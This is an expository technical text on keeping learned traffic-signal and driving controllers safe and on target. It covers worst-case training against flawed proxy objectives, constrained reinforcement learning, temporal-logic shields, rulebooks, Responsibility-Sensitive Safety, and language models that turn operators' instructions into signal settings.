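A program, rather than a person, judged all of these runs, generating its answers from the true objective with some random error. In a small grid-world task, doubling the error made the results worse. People who watch long traffic simulations may well make different mistakes from the program's. They may also want different things, as a motorway driver might if they sincerely preferred the run with the blocked ramp.

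### Planning for the worst plausible objective

The occupancy penalty relies on one proxy and discourages the controller from straying from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues instead consider every objective that has a given correlation with the proxy under that policy. They train the controller to do as well as possible on whichever of these objectives it scores lowest on, because they assume the true objective is among them.

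This could require an endless search through possible objectives, but they found a formula for the worst case. With the proxy rescaled to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one under the reference policy, the controller maximises

*r* · *G*_proxy − √(1 − *r*²) · √(*χ*² − *G*_proxy²)

The formula resembles the earlier objective, with two changes. It subtracts the squared proxy gain from the divergence, which reduces the penalty for changes in behaviour that are needed to earn the proxy reward. It also changes the penalty's relative weight, which is √(1 − *r*²)/*r* once the whole expression is divided by *r*. This weight is 0.48 when *r* is 0.9, close to the earlier 0.44, but 3.2 when *r* is 0.3, compared with 0.95 before. The worst-case method therefore restricts the controller much more when the proxy is weak.

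Liu and colleagues tested it on the merge, using a different scale from the figures above. Higher scores are again better:

| Method | True reward | Worst case, any objective in the set | Worst case, weighted sums of speed, acceleration and headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | 0 | 0 |
| Occupancy penalty | −666 | −19,600 | −0.69 |
| Worst-case training | −750 | −268 | −0.06 |
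| Worst-case training, weighted sums only | −675 | −11,900 | +0.20 |

The two worst-case columns are in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, so the reference policy scores zero in both. Headway is the gap between vehicles.

Worst-case training gave up some true reward to protect against objectives that the designers had not thought of. The figure of −19,600 may overstate the risk of the occupancy penalty, because the worst objective in such a large set can be one that no person would hold. When the adversary can only reweight three ordinary features of traffic, the gap shrinks to less than one standard deviation. The version of the method that assumes this structure also earned nearly as much true reward as the occupancy penalty, but it does worse if the designers leave out a feature that matters. When Liu and colleagues scored the policies on commute time instead of speed,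 its worst case fell from +0.20 to −0.12.

The restricted version also produces a list of weights that shows which features the worst objective would exploit. An engineer could use the list to find a weak spot in the proxy, but it needs careful reading because the largest weight went to acceleration during training on the merge and usually to headway when the finished policies were evaluated.

Choosing *r* is the hardest practical step. Liu and colleagues trained the method with nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and on the merge only 0.3 and 0.4 produced policies that beat the reference policy on true reward. The other seven did worse than the reference, which is reward hacking by the definition above. However, an engineer can calculate worst-case scores without knowing the true objective, and the two good settings had by far the best ones. Liu and colleagues used this score to select 0.3. In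 the same tests, two weights for the occupancy penalty that differed by about 4 per cent gave true rewards of −689 and −1,109, a gap that the change in weight can hardly explain.

An authority could also estimate *r* from data if it can measure the true objective some of the time, say by surveying complete journeys for a few weeks. Liu and colleagues suggest calculating a confidence interval and using its lower end to be cautious. With 100 independent observations and a sample correlation of 0.6, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. Readings taken a second apart on the same road are not independent, so a morning of detector data would give a much wider interval than the same number of independent readings.

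### Keeping a record of the objective

Using these methods means choosing a proxy, a base policy, a penalty weight and whose comparisons to use. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes recording such decisions in a Reward Report, a document that tracks what a learning system optimises and the assumptions behind that choice. Its owners update the report as the system and its effects change.

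Suppose an authority installs a learned controller at a motorway exit and keeps a log of the controller's objective. In the first entry, it might explain that the controller maximises mean speed past the exit because the detectors already measure speed and past data link it to shorter journeys. It would also record the assumption that traffic leaving the motorway can clear the local streets, and set a queue length at which engineers must review the objective. If residents then complain that cars are blocking their road, the authority would record the complaints, the queue data that confirmed them, the new penalty for queues, and the person who approved the penalty's weight.

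A record like this would have been useful in Minnesota's dispute over ramp delay. It also lets an engineer who finds an odd queue penalty in the software five years later see which complaint led to it before deciding whether to remove it. Keeping the record does not by itself reveal blocked ramps, though, and complaints will be recorded only if the authority gives residents a way to make them and assigns someone to read them.

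### Inheriting the faults of the present system

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues object that the occupancy penalty, by discouraging departures from familiar behaviour, may also preserve whatever is wrong with that behaviour. If the reference policy is poor, a strong penalty keeps the controller close to it, while a weak one lets the controller exploit the proxy again. They argue that in such cases no penalty weight is likely to give near-optimal results, and that the objective has to change.

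The penalty still allows a policy to improve on the base policy. In the merge results, the best penalised policy roughly halved the commute-time score of human-like driving. A city could also use its best existing signal plan, rather than human behaviour, as the base policy. *Correlated Proxies* shows that a near-optimal base policy leads to a near-optimal result when the bound holds at zero or above. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that replacing the reference policy with the latest learned one after each round, a possible way to move away from a poor starting policy, brought no substantial improvement.

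Their own method avoids the problem because it uses the reference policy only for comparison. Even a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as the realistic ones. The method then relies on the judges to notice the fault, and people who have always waited a long time at a crossing may not rate a run lower for long waits.

A chi-squared penalty also allows a new policy to correct the base policy's faults but does not encourage it to. Suppose that under the old Minnesota meters, the system spent 10 per cent of its time with very long ramp queues. A new policy that avoided those situations and otherwise kept the same mix would have a divergence of only 1/0.9 − 1, or about 0.11, so the penalty would barely discourage it. But if the controller's objective were to maximise motorway speed, that objective would not reward shorter queues, and neither would the penalty, because long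 queues were normal under the base policy.

A remedy that requires something new incurs a much larger penalty. For example, a junction may never have had a stage in which all traffic stops and pedestrians cross in every direction. The base policy never uses that stage, so any policy that does has infinite divergence from it, however many people would benefit. Engineers would have to run the stage by hand for a while and add the results to the base policy's data before a controller trained this way could choose it.

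## Constraints that may not be traded away

The occupancy penalty discourages unfamiliar behaviour, but a controller will still choose such behaviour if the gain on its proxy outweighs the penalty. This trade-off is reasonable for most traffic decisions, but no gain may justify breaking a hard constraint, such as the ban on green for two crossing streams at once. Engineers can state a limit in several ways, and the weaker ones still allow the controller to break it.

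### Penalties and limits on averages

The simplest way to impose a constraint is to put a penalty in the reward. Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, trained signal controllers in simulations of Hangzhou, Jinan and New York. They wanted to keep lights from staying green too long and the controller from skipping the same light or phase too many times in a row. Three standard learning methods received the reward *r* − *ζc* at each step, where *r* is the traffic reward, *c* is the share of lights or phases that break the limit, and *ζ* is a fixed weight. As with any soft constraint, a large enough gain in the traffic reward outweighs the penalty.

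The right weight is hard to guess. In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer sets a limit instead, and training finds the weight. (A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model behind reinforcement learning, with states, actions and rewards.) The controller has to

maximise E[Σ *γ*ᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] subject to E[Σ *γ*ᵗ *C*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] ≤ *d*

Here *C* is the cost of a violation, *d* is the limit, and E[…] is the average over everything that could happen under the policy. Training maximises the return minus *λ* × (cost − *d*), and it adjusts the multiplier *λ* as it goes:

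*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *α* × (cost − *d*))

If the limit is 0.10, the measured cost is 0.30 and the step size *α* is 0.5, *λ* rises by 0.1. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it. Satheesh and Powell add a neural network that estimates the cost, because the usual estimates can be wrong early in training and push *λ* the wrong way.

Their method earned 10 to 13 per cent more traffic reward on average than the three methods with a fixed penalty. It also had the fewest violations in almost every test, though it did not eliminate them. When all three limits applied together, its lead fell to 0.22 per cent over the next-best method, which had slightly shorter delays but broke the limits more often.

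*Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Chandra, Navneet and colleagues, 2026) requires the expected longest wait across 16 junctions to be at most 120 seconds. The main weakness is that this limit applies to an average. If the longest wait were 110 seconds on 99 days out of 100 and 1,000 seconds on the other day, the average would be 118.9 seconds, which meets the limit even though somebody waited almost 17 minutes. The paper reports a safety rate of 95.2 per cent, against 69 per cent for a standard learning method. This is a large improvement, but it falls short of the "hard safety constraints" that the introduction calls for, because a hard constraint would allow no failures.

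Averaging over places can also hide a violation. Satheesh and Powell average their cost over all junctions. The New York network has 48, so a junction where every light breaks the limit all day adds only 1/48, or about 0.02, to the cost. They acknowledge that their method cannot correct violations at an individual junction, and they suggest that future work turn the limits into hard constraints.

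### Rules about every moment

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about the order and timing of events. It has an operator G, for "always", and an operator F, for "eventually", to which an engineer can add a deadline. Two rules for a junction might be

G ¬(north–south green ∧ east–west green)

G (button pressed → F≤90 s walk signal)

The first constraint forbids the two greens from ever appearing together. The second requires a walk signal within 90 seconds of every press of the button. A single late walk signal breaks this rule, however short the other waits were. Without the deadline, a pedestrian who had waited an hour could not prove a violation, because the walk signal might still come.

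*A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins for Testing Automated Driving Controllers* (2025) describes a store of traffic rules written as temporal logic formulas, from which an existing tool, TuLiP, builds a safety filter for an automated vehicle. To cover a new situation, an engineer adds a formula instead of rewriting a tree of if-then conditions.

### A shield at a junction

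A shield is a component that checks each action the controller proposes and replaces any that would break a hard constraint. Suppose a junction has separate phases for north–south traffic, east–west traffic, turning traffic and pedestrians. Every green light for vehicles must last at least 15 seconds, every phase change must include 6 seconds of clearance (amber, then red in all directions), and no pedestrian may wait more than 100 seconds.

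North–south traffic has had green for 9 seconds when the learned policy proposes a switch to east–west. The shield rejects the switch because the minimum green is 15 seconds. When the policy proposes the same switch at 15 seconds, the shield allows it but inserts the 6 seconds of clearance before east–west turns green.

To enforce the pedestrian limit, the shield must calculate when the walk signal would come if it allowed a proposed switch. Suppose someone has been waiting for 80 seconds when the policy proposes that switch. An east–west green is safe in itself, but the junction would need 6 seconds to clear north–south traffic, 15 seconds for the minimum east–west green and 6 more to clear it, so the walk signal would come after 107 seconds. The shield therefore rejects the switch and starts the pedestrian phase, which arrives after 86 seconds. It can accept another vehicle phase only if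 the pedestrian has waited 73 seconds or less.

Many learned signal controllers already have simple limits of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) fixes the order of phases and keeps each green between 15 and 60 seconds, so the policy chooses only how long each green lasts within that range. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) inserts a 5-second clearance at every phase change, and the policy cannot shorten it.

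These calculations are reliable because the equipment determines the timings. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes that condition explicit, guaranteeing safety during and after training if the designers know how actions can lead to unsafe states. Shields are harder to build for vehicles because, as *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) points out, a shield for a merging car depends on accurate predictions of what the surrounding drivers will do.

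If nobody knows how the system behaves, the shield can use a learned model of it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) tested this on tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Safety violations occurred early in training, while the model was still inaccurate, and then stopped. Without the shield, the policy was still unsafe at the end of training, because training had optimized it for reward while the shield handled safety. An operator who switched off such a shield to deal with a fault would be left with an unsafe controller.

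### Interlocks outside the controller

A shield is software and can have bugs, so junctions and railways have a further layer of protection that does not rely on the controller. In a North American signal cabinet, a conflict monitor checks the voltages going to the lamps against a table of which greens may appear together. It does not need information about traffic or the cause of a controller error. If it detects a forbidden pair for more than about half a second, it disconnects the controller and sets the signals to flashing, and they usually stay that way until a technician resets the monitor.

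Railway interlocking blocks unsafe route requests before they affect a train. When a signaller or a traffic management program requests a route, the interlocking clears the signal only after checking that the points are in position and locked, that the track is clear, and that no conflicting route is in use. Software that decides which train goes first can therefore delay hundreds of passengers with a bad choice, but it cannot send two trains onto the same stretch of track as long as the interlocking works.

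Both devices depend on a safe state that is easy to reach. Drivers can treat flashing signals at a junction as stop signs, and a train can wait at a red signal. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so airspace software has no equally simple state to fall back on.

### What enforcement did to traffic

Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, tested learned signal controllers under rules that were absent from their training. They trained the controllers in a simulator that allowed any phase to follow any other, then ran them in a second simulator, which stood in for the real world and enforced rules derived from signal plans in Tempe and Bullhead City, Arizona. These plans use barriers. The phases on one side of a barrier must end before those on the other side can begin (Kwesiga and colleagues). The barrier rules forbade about 43 per cent of phase changes, and a stricter set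 allowed each phase only one successor.

When a controller without a shield requested a forbidden change, the junction ignored the request and kept the current phase, so the signals never showed anything illegal. The table gives average travel times in seconds for one type of controller.

| Network and rules | No adjustment | Retrained on random rules | Retrained, with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
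| Tempe, 1 junction, barriers (lag version) | 1,007 | 164 | 161 |
| Bullhead City, 1 junction, barriers (lead-lag version) | 1,877 | 160 | 150 |
| Tempe, 1 junction, fixed order | 198 | 195 | 179 |
| Tempe, 16 junctions, barriers (lead-lag version) | 229 | 148 | 212 |

Without retraining, traffic at the single junctions nearly stopped under the barrier rules. In Bullhead City, 199 vehicles got through in an hour, compared with about 1,370 after retraining. The controller was probably repeating a request that the rules blocked, so the same phase stayed green until its maximum time ran out. A plain timetable that stepped through the phases in order did almost as badly at the Tempe junction (888 seconds), so learning was not the cause. An engineer who adds a safety rule therefore also has to decide what the junction does when the rule blocks a request.

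The shield replaces a forbidden request with the policy's highest-ranked legal choice, which reduced forbidden requests to zero. It usually shortened journeys too, but in one case on the 16-junction network it made them much longer. It can't prevent a phase from reaching its maximum green time, when the junction forces the phase to end. On the 16-junction network, these forced endings fell from 904 to 596 an hour.

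Al Rafi and colleagues did not test adding a shield without retraining the controller, so the table cannot show how well a shield alone would have prevented the gridlock. Each result comes from a single training run, and the simulations contain no pedestrians.

### When the rules cannot all hold

A shield works only if at least one action satisfies every rule. Suppose each of four phases needs 30 seconds of green followed by 6 seconds of clearance. The full cycle is 4 × 36 = 144 seconds, so each phase goes 144 − 30 = 114 seconds without a green. If the council promises that nobody will face a red for more than 100 seconds, no schedule can meet that limit along with the other rules, however good the learning algorithm is.

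Such conflicts are a major source of failures in other automated systems. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) describes a filter that keeps robots at safe distances from people and from each other. In four of its test scenarios, all 466 violations began within a second of a conflict between constraints, although only about 2 to 3 per cent of all moments in the runs followed a conflict that closely. The conflicts arose mostly when people walked towards a drone or a robot with a hazardous load. The filter still helped, because a learned policy without it broke the safety rules in every run.

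At the junction, the engineer has four obvious ways out. The table shows how far each would break the rules.

| Plan | Clearance short by | Green short by | Longest red over the limit by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present timings | 0 s | 0 s | 14 s |
| Cut every green to 25 s | 0 s | 5 s | 0 s |
| Cut every clearance to 2.5 s | 3.5 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| Skip one phase every other cycle | 0 s | 30 s | 122 s |

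A rulebook is a way to choose among possible outcomes. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed the idea for nuTonomy's self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, and they note that it would work in other fields. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, and the rules have an order of priority. One outcome ranks above another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-priority rule it violates less.

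If the engineer ranks clearance first, the limit on red second and the length of green third, the best option is to cut the greens to 25 seconds. This reduces capacity only slightly, because the share of the cycle with a green falls from 83 to 81 per cent. But if the greens last 30 seconds because slow walkers need that long to cross, the length of green should rank above the limit on red, and the present timings are best. Skipping a phase is not the best option under any ranking, because it is worse than the present timings on two rules and better on none.

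The ranking can also be incomplete. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) allows one rule to outrank another, be equivalent to it, or be incomparable with it. If green time and the limit on red are incomparable, the rulebook still rules out skipping a phase and cutting the clearance, but it does not rank the other two plans. This shows the council which decision it has not made. The paper also uses rulebooks in a control method that relaxes the lowest-priority rules first when a vehicle cannot satisfy every rule.

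Strict priority can produce absurd results. If the limit on red outranks green time and the council lowers it to 60 seconds, each green has to shrink to 12 seconds. Clearance then takes up 24 seconds of a 72-second cycle, or a third of the time. The engineer can prevent this with a minimum green that ranks above the limit on red, but only if someone foresees the problem. Even a ranking that looks sensible therefore needs testing with extreme numbers. Deciding whose interests should rank higher is a separate question about conflicting values.

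### A safe distance that also assigns fault

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is the best-known attempt to write hard driving rules as formulas. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published it in 2017. Its rule for following another car assumes a bad but plausible case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car keeps accelerating during its reaction time and then brakes only moderately. The gap must be at least

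*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / (2*b*ₘᵢₙ) − *v*_f² / (2*b*ₘₐₓ)

where *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the reaction time, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration, *b*ₘᵢₙ is the least braking it promises to apply, and *b*ₘₐₓ is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

In this example, both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour). The rear car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared during its reaction time of 0.5 seconds, so it travels 10 + 0.375 metres, or about 10.4, and reaches 21.5 metres a second. Braking at the minimum of 4 metres per second squared, it then needs 21.5² / 8 = 57.8 metres to stop. The front car, braking at the maximum of 8 metres per second squared, stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The safe gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

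The same rule determines fault. When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make a "proper response", which here means braking at 4 metres per second squared or more once the half-second has passed. If it doesn't and hits the front car, it is at fault. If a car from the next lane cuts in 20 metres ahead at the same speed, that car has created the dangerous gap, so it is at fault if the rear car responds properly and they still collide. The 2017 paper proves that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules and the assumptions about braking and reaction held. RSS defines fault only within its model, and a court may assign it differently.

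The most common criticism is about the choice of numbers, because whoever picks the braking figure also decides how much traffic the road can carry. If the rear car must brake at 8 metres per second squared instead of 4, the required gap falls from 43 metres to 14. With cars 5 metres long, a lane could then carry about 3,700 cars an hour at that speed instead of 1,500. Supporters reply that the formula at least makes the figure explicit, so regulators can set it. The engineering standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, similarly lists the assumptions that such a model should cover and leaves others to set the values.

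A car's braking ability also changes from moment to moment on real roads. Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast argued in 2019 that slopes, bends and slippery surfaces make it hard for a car to determine how well it or nearby cars can brake. If the rear car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared on a wet road while the car ahead, which has better tyres, can still brake at 8, the safe gap is 62 metres. A car can adjust its braking assumptions to the weather, but only if it detects the change in time.

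A third criticism is that a car can avoid fault without avoiding harm. If the front car hits a fallen tree, it stops far more abruptly than brakes could stop it, and the rear car may crash into it without having broken the distance rule. The rear car would need a gap of 68 metres to be safe even then. RSS partly addresses this with a further rule that a car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. Railway signalling is usually stricter, leaving a following train enough room to stop even if the train ahead stops instantly. This reduces capacity, which railways accept because trains take so long to stop.

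Traffic signals can use the method behind the distance formula, which is to write down the worst case a rule must withstand. For a junction, that might be the slowest pedestrian and a driver who enters at the last moment of amber. The formula itself does not apply, because signals have no gap to keep.

### Finding the constraints and placing them

All these methods depend on somebody knowing which limits to write. Hazard analysis is a systematic way to find them. Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, applies STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to warehouse robots at Amazon. STPA starts with the losses that people want to prevent, such as an injured worker, and then lists the hazards that could lead to them, such as a robot moving fast near people. Each hazard becomes a constraint. In this example, the robot may go no faster than 1 metre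 a second within 2 metres of a person, and no faster than 0.5 metres a second within 1 metre.

The next step is to work out how each command in the system could cause a hazard. A stop command, for example, could be missing, come too late or last too long. Analysts then look for causes, including cases where nothing has broken. In one of Negri's scenarios, 50 robots operate in a system designed for 20, and their response delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At 2 metres a second, a robot travels 36 centimetres during the delay instead of 4.

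The same questions apply to the end of a pedestrian phase. If the command comes too early, someone is still in the road. If it never comes, traffic backs up, perhaps across the next junction. If it comes on time but a camera has failed to detect a wheelchair user, the timing rule has been met but the person is still in danger. Negri's requirement for detecting hazards is 98 per cent across 50,000 scenarios, which would permit 1,000 misses. The design allows no exceptions to the speed limit near people, but the robot can obey that limit only when it detects the person. The design is still a proposal, and its pilot with ten robots has not yet taken place.

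Layered designs deal with this by checking different things at different times. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) write about agents built on language models in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, but their argument is more general. A system can check a plan against instructions and policy before it acts. It needs current sensor data to check whether it is in its operational design domain, the conditions it is meant to work in. It can check that the motion itself is safe only during the action. They conclude that no single check can cover all three.

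Each layer can be wrong. If the first check is right 99 per cent of the time, and each later check is right 99 per cent of the time when the ones before it were, all three are right 0.99³, or about 97 per cent, of the time. A junction that makes a decision every ten seconds makes 8,640 a day, so at that rate it would fail about 260 times a day. Such probabilities may be acceptable for a delivery robot's errands, but they are a good reason to keep the conflict monitor at a junction.

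Several traffic designs already handle constraints and choices in separate layers. In *A Hierarchical Signal Coordination and Control System* (2025), one module determines which phases are feasible and a learned policy chooses among them. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) puts a safety filter between a language model's recommendations and the signals. *Fair and Safe* (Shi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers automated vehicles at a junction without lights. An upper layer chooses which vehicle may follow its planned path, based on factors such as how long each has waited, and a lower layer adjusts movements to prevent collisions. The design had no collisions in simulation. Because the layers are separate, engineers can change the priority rule without changing the collision filter.

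Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, objects to any design that only checks one step at a time, because a series of permitted steps can add up to an unacceptable result. For example, if four phases run in a fixed order with 6 seconds of clearance after each, a controller can keep every green within the 15-to-60-second limits and still leave one phase without a green for 204 seconds, by giving the other three 60 seconds each.

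Basir proposes specifying the states a system must never reach, then designing it so that no sequence of steps leads there. Basir does this with Petri nets, diagrams in which actions move tokens between places. At a junction, a single token could represent the right of way. A signal phase would take the token before turning green and return it after clearance, so two conflicting phases could never hold it at once. Basir also claims that a system that can reach a forbidden state will do so if it runs long enough. This seems too strong, because it assumes that the controller always has some chance of taking every path, and a fixed policy might never take the harmful one. Blocking that path is still safer than relying on the policy.

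### Do rules only move the problem?

A sceptic could object that designers who cannot write a complete reward will not write complete rules either. The car that stopped on the ramp supports this objection. It hit nobody and kept a safe distance, so a shield against collisions would have let it stay there forever, and it would have been blameless under RSS. Only a rule about waiting would have made it move, and the designers would have had to think of that rule first. Bensalem and colleagues also list how to translate informal intentions into checkable rules as an open problem.

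Rules can also cause harm, as the gridlocked junctions in Arizona's simulated traffic show. A controller trained on a flawed objective will tend to operate at its limits. If its objective rewards long green lights on the main road, a 60-second maximum may become the normal length.

But the objection is much weaker for physical conflicts. The standard American layout that Kwesiga and colleagues use has eight phases, which make 28 possible pairs. Eight pairs are compatible, and the other 20 must never be green together. No comparable list exists for good traffic flow or fair waiting times. An engineer can check the whole list of phase pairs in an afternoon, and it stays correct until someone alters the junction, even if traffic changes.

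A limit on waiting falls somewhere between the two. People can argue about whether it should be 90 seconds or 120, and it may conflict with other rules, as the 100-second promise did. But even a badly chosen limit caps the harm from a bad objective. Under a four-minute limit on ramp waits, like the one Minnesota adopted for its local ramps, a controller that maximised mean speed could still have held a driver for four minutes, but not indefinitely.

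## Turning an operator's instructions into constraints

Engineers usually set limits such as a maximum ramp wait well in advance, but staff in a traffic control centre also need to change priorities at a few minutes' notice, and they think of the change in ordinary words. A duty manager might type "give the hospital route priority tonight". A controller that works with queues and signal phases cannot use that sentence, so an engineer or a piece of software has to translate it. Several research groups now use large language models to do this.

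### From a sentence to a signal setting

The software first parses the sentence into an action (priority), an object (the hospital route) and a time (tonight). It then grounds those words in the network by finding the junctions on the route, the phases that serve it and the traffic there now. Next it formalises the request as a rule or a number and compares the result with the rules already in force. The manager confirms or corrects this version. The controller acts on it only after this step, within the limits that a shield enforces. When conditions change, somebody has to revise or withdraw the rule.

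*Chat2SPaT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) automated much of this sequence for fixed-time signals. A language model turns an engineer's loose description of a plan into a structured list of phases and durations. Ordinary scripts then do the arithmetic, and the tool prompts the engineer to revise the plan if two movements conflict or a walk signal is too short. The tool was more than 94 per cent accurate on a test set of 306 descriptions. Its checks would not catch the model adding ten seconds to the wrong street, because the plan would still be legal, and only the engineer could recognise the error.

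Formal checking has the same weakness. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) describes a method in which a language model writes both a formal model of a plan and the temporal-logic properties that the plan should satisfy. A separate program then tests the formal model against those properties. If the language model misreads the plan in the same way both times, the test will presumably pass.

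Telecommunications engineers call this intent-based networking. An operator states the result they want, and software configures the network to deliver it. *An LLM-Driven Traffic-Control xApp for Dynamic 5G RAN Intents* (Triolo, Valcarenghi and Paolini, 2026) describes a test on an emulated 5G network, where the operator set bounds on delay, packet loss and data rate. A language model proposed each configuration. A conventional program then removed unsupported actions, forced every number into a permitted range, and restored a default if the proposal was unusable. On average, the network met all the current bounds in 91 per cent of five-second periods, compared with 52 per cent for a fixed configuration. It often missed them just after the instructions changed, while queued data was still draining. A road junction would have a similar lag, because new signal timings don't remove the cars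 already waiting.

### What "priority tonight" leaves open

A colleague in the control room would probably know what the duty manager meant. Software has to settle at least the following points.

| Left open | A narrow reading | A broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Which vehicles | Ambulances on emergency calls | All traffic on the route |
| Which hours | 20:00 to 06:00 | From now until somebody ends it |
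| What delay others may bear | Nobody waits more than 120 seconds | Whatever the route needs |
| Who can cancel it | The duty manager, with automatic expiry | Any operator, the police or the hospital |

The green time lost by the side streets depends heavily on which vehicles the instruction covers. If twelve ambulances pass in those ten hours and each takes 30 seconds of green from the side streets, the side streets lose six minutes. If all traffic on the route gets 20 extra seconds in every 90-second cycle, the side streets lose 400 × 20 = 8,000 seconds, or more than two hours. The hours can be just as unclear, since at half past midnight "tonight" could mean the next few hours or the following evening.

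With the narrow reading, the formal version might be

G (ambulance within 300 m → F≤15 s green on its approach)

G (person waiting → F≤120 s green or walk signal)

The first rule conflicts with the timings in the earlier shield example. If a side street had just turned green, an ambulance would wait 21 seconds (15 of minimum green and 6 of clearance). The manager could accept that wait. An ambulance at 50 kilometres an hour travels 292 metres in 21 seconds, so detecting it 300 metres away gives the signal just enough time to change, provided no queue blocks its way. The alternative is to let ambulances cut the side street's green short, but that changes a hard constraint, which a duty manager may not have the authority to do. Several ambulances in a row could also keep a pedestrian waiting past 120 seconds, so someone has to rank the two rules.

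### A language model that picks the phase

*LLMLight* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) puts a language model in direct control of traffic signals. Before each change, software counts the queueing and approaching vehicles in every lane and writes the counts as text. The prompt also includes a description of the junction, the four available phases, and advice to favour long queues over distant vehicles. The model writes out its reasoning and chooses a phase, which stays green for 30 seconds.

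They tested the design in simulations of 12 junctions in Jinan, 16 in Hangzhou and 196 in New York. The table gives average travel times in seconds for one traffic dataset from each Chinese city. Max-pressure is a conventional method that gives green to the phase with the greatest build-up of traffic, and LightGPT is a smaller language model that Lai and colleagues trained for the task.

| Controller | Jinan | Hangzhou |
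|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | 482 | 616 |
| Max-pressure | 282 | 325 |
| Best reinforcement learning method | 275 | 304 |
| GPT-3.5 | 537 | 463 |
| GPT-4 | 275 | 319 |
| LightGPT | 274 | 311 |

LightGPT roughly tied with the best reinforcement learning method, which also had information from neighbouring junctions. After training in Jinan, LightGPT adapted better to the New York network, where the strongest reinforcement learning methods had waiting times 50 to 58 per cent longer. GPT-3.5 did worse than a fixed timetable in Jinan, so general fluency did not guarantee sensible control, although newer models may well do better. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also point to a later test of a similar idea, in which language models did far worse than max-pressure.

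The model can choose only among phases without conflicting movements, but it could still neglect a side street, because the advice about queues is only text in a prompt. The duty manager's instruction would also be only text, so the model could fail to follow it too.

Li and colleagues found only one live pilot, which tested a system called Traffic-R1 at ten junctions. The system ran under expert supervision during weekday evening peaks, in alternate weeks over six weeks. Its developers reported an average queue of 31.3, compared with 34.5 under manual control, but did not state the units. The 9 per cent difference may have had other causes, since there is no evidence that traffic was equally heavy in both sets of weeks.

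### A language model above a conventional controller

*Virtual Traffic Police* (Wei, Wang and Yang, 2026) uses a conventional controller to run the signals and a language model only to adjust the controller's settings after an incident. One of its controllers uses max-pressure, which picks the phase with the largest total of *c* × *w*, where *w* is the pressure on each movement (roughly, the queue before the junction minus the queue after it) and *c* is the rate at which cars can leave the lane. Engineers normally fix *c* in advance, but after a crash the fixed value is wrong because a blocked lane has a long queue and no cars can leave it.

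The software receives a report of the incident's time, place and type, then searches a small database for similar incidents and how engineers handled them. The language model uses these cases to identify which lanes the incident affects and propose new values of *c*. A second call to a language model evaluates the reasoning, and the software stores the evaluation for next time. The conventional controller then chooses phases using the new values, within its usual minimum and maximum green times. The published algorithm applies the new values even if the evaluation is negative, so the check can improve the next response but does not block a bad one.

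Suppose roadworks block a lane where 20 cars are queueing, while 12 wait on the crossing street, and *c* starts at 1 for both. The controller compares 20 with 12 and gives green to cars that cannot move. Setting *c* to 0 for the blocked lane gives the crossing street green instead. In a roadworks example that Wei and colleagues describe, the model set *c* to 0 when given past cases, to 0.5 without them, and to 0.7 when the prompt also lacked step-by-step guidance. With the invented queues above, 0.5 would be low enough to give the crossing street green (10 against 12), but 0.7 would not (14 against 12).

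The tests covered one simulated junction during an hour of the morning peak. These are the results in heavy traffic, with a second controller that plans ahead by predicting queues:

| Incident and measure | Max-pressure alone | With language model | Predictive controller alone | With language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, average delay | 306 s | 232 s | 216 s | 185 s |
| Roadworks, average delay | 140 s | 135 s | 136 s | 122 s |
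| Ambulance, its own delay | 98 s | 0–6 s | 50 s | 2–5 s |
| Elderly pedestrians who crossed in time | 30% | 99% | 19% | 83–97% |

The ranges cover two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. The database held past cases for crashes and roadworks but none for the other two incidents, so the last two rows show the second attempt, when the software could draw on the verdict from the first. On the first attempt with max-pressure, GPT-4o still left the ambulance delayed by 71 seconds. Fewer elderly pedestrians got across in time with a bare prompt (4 or 16 per cent) than with no language model. Wei and colleagues do not report how the longer crossing times affected drivers.

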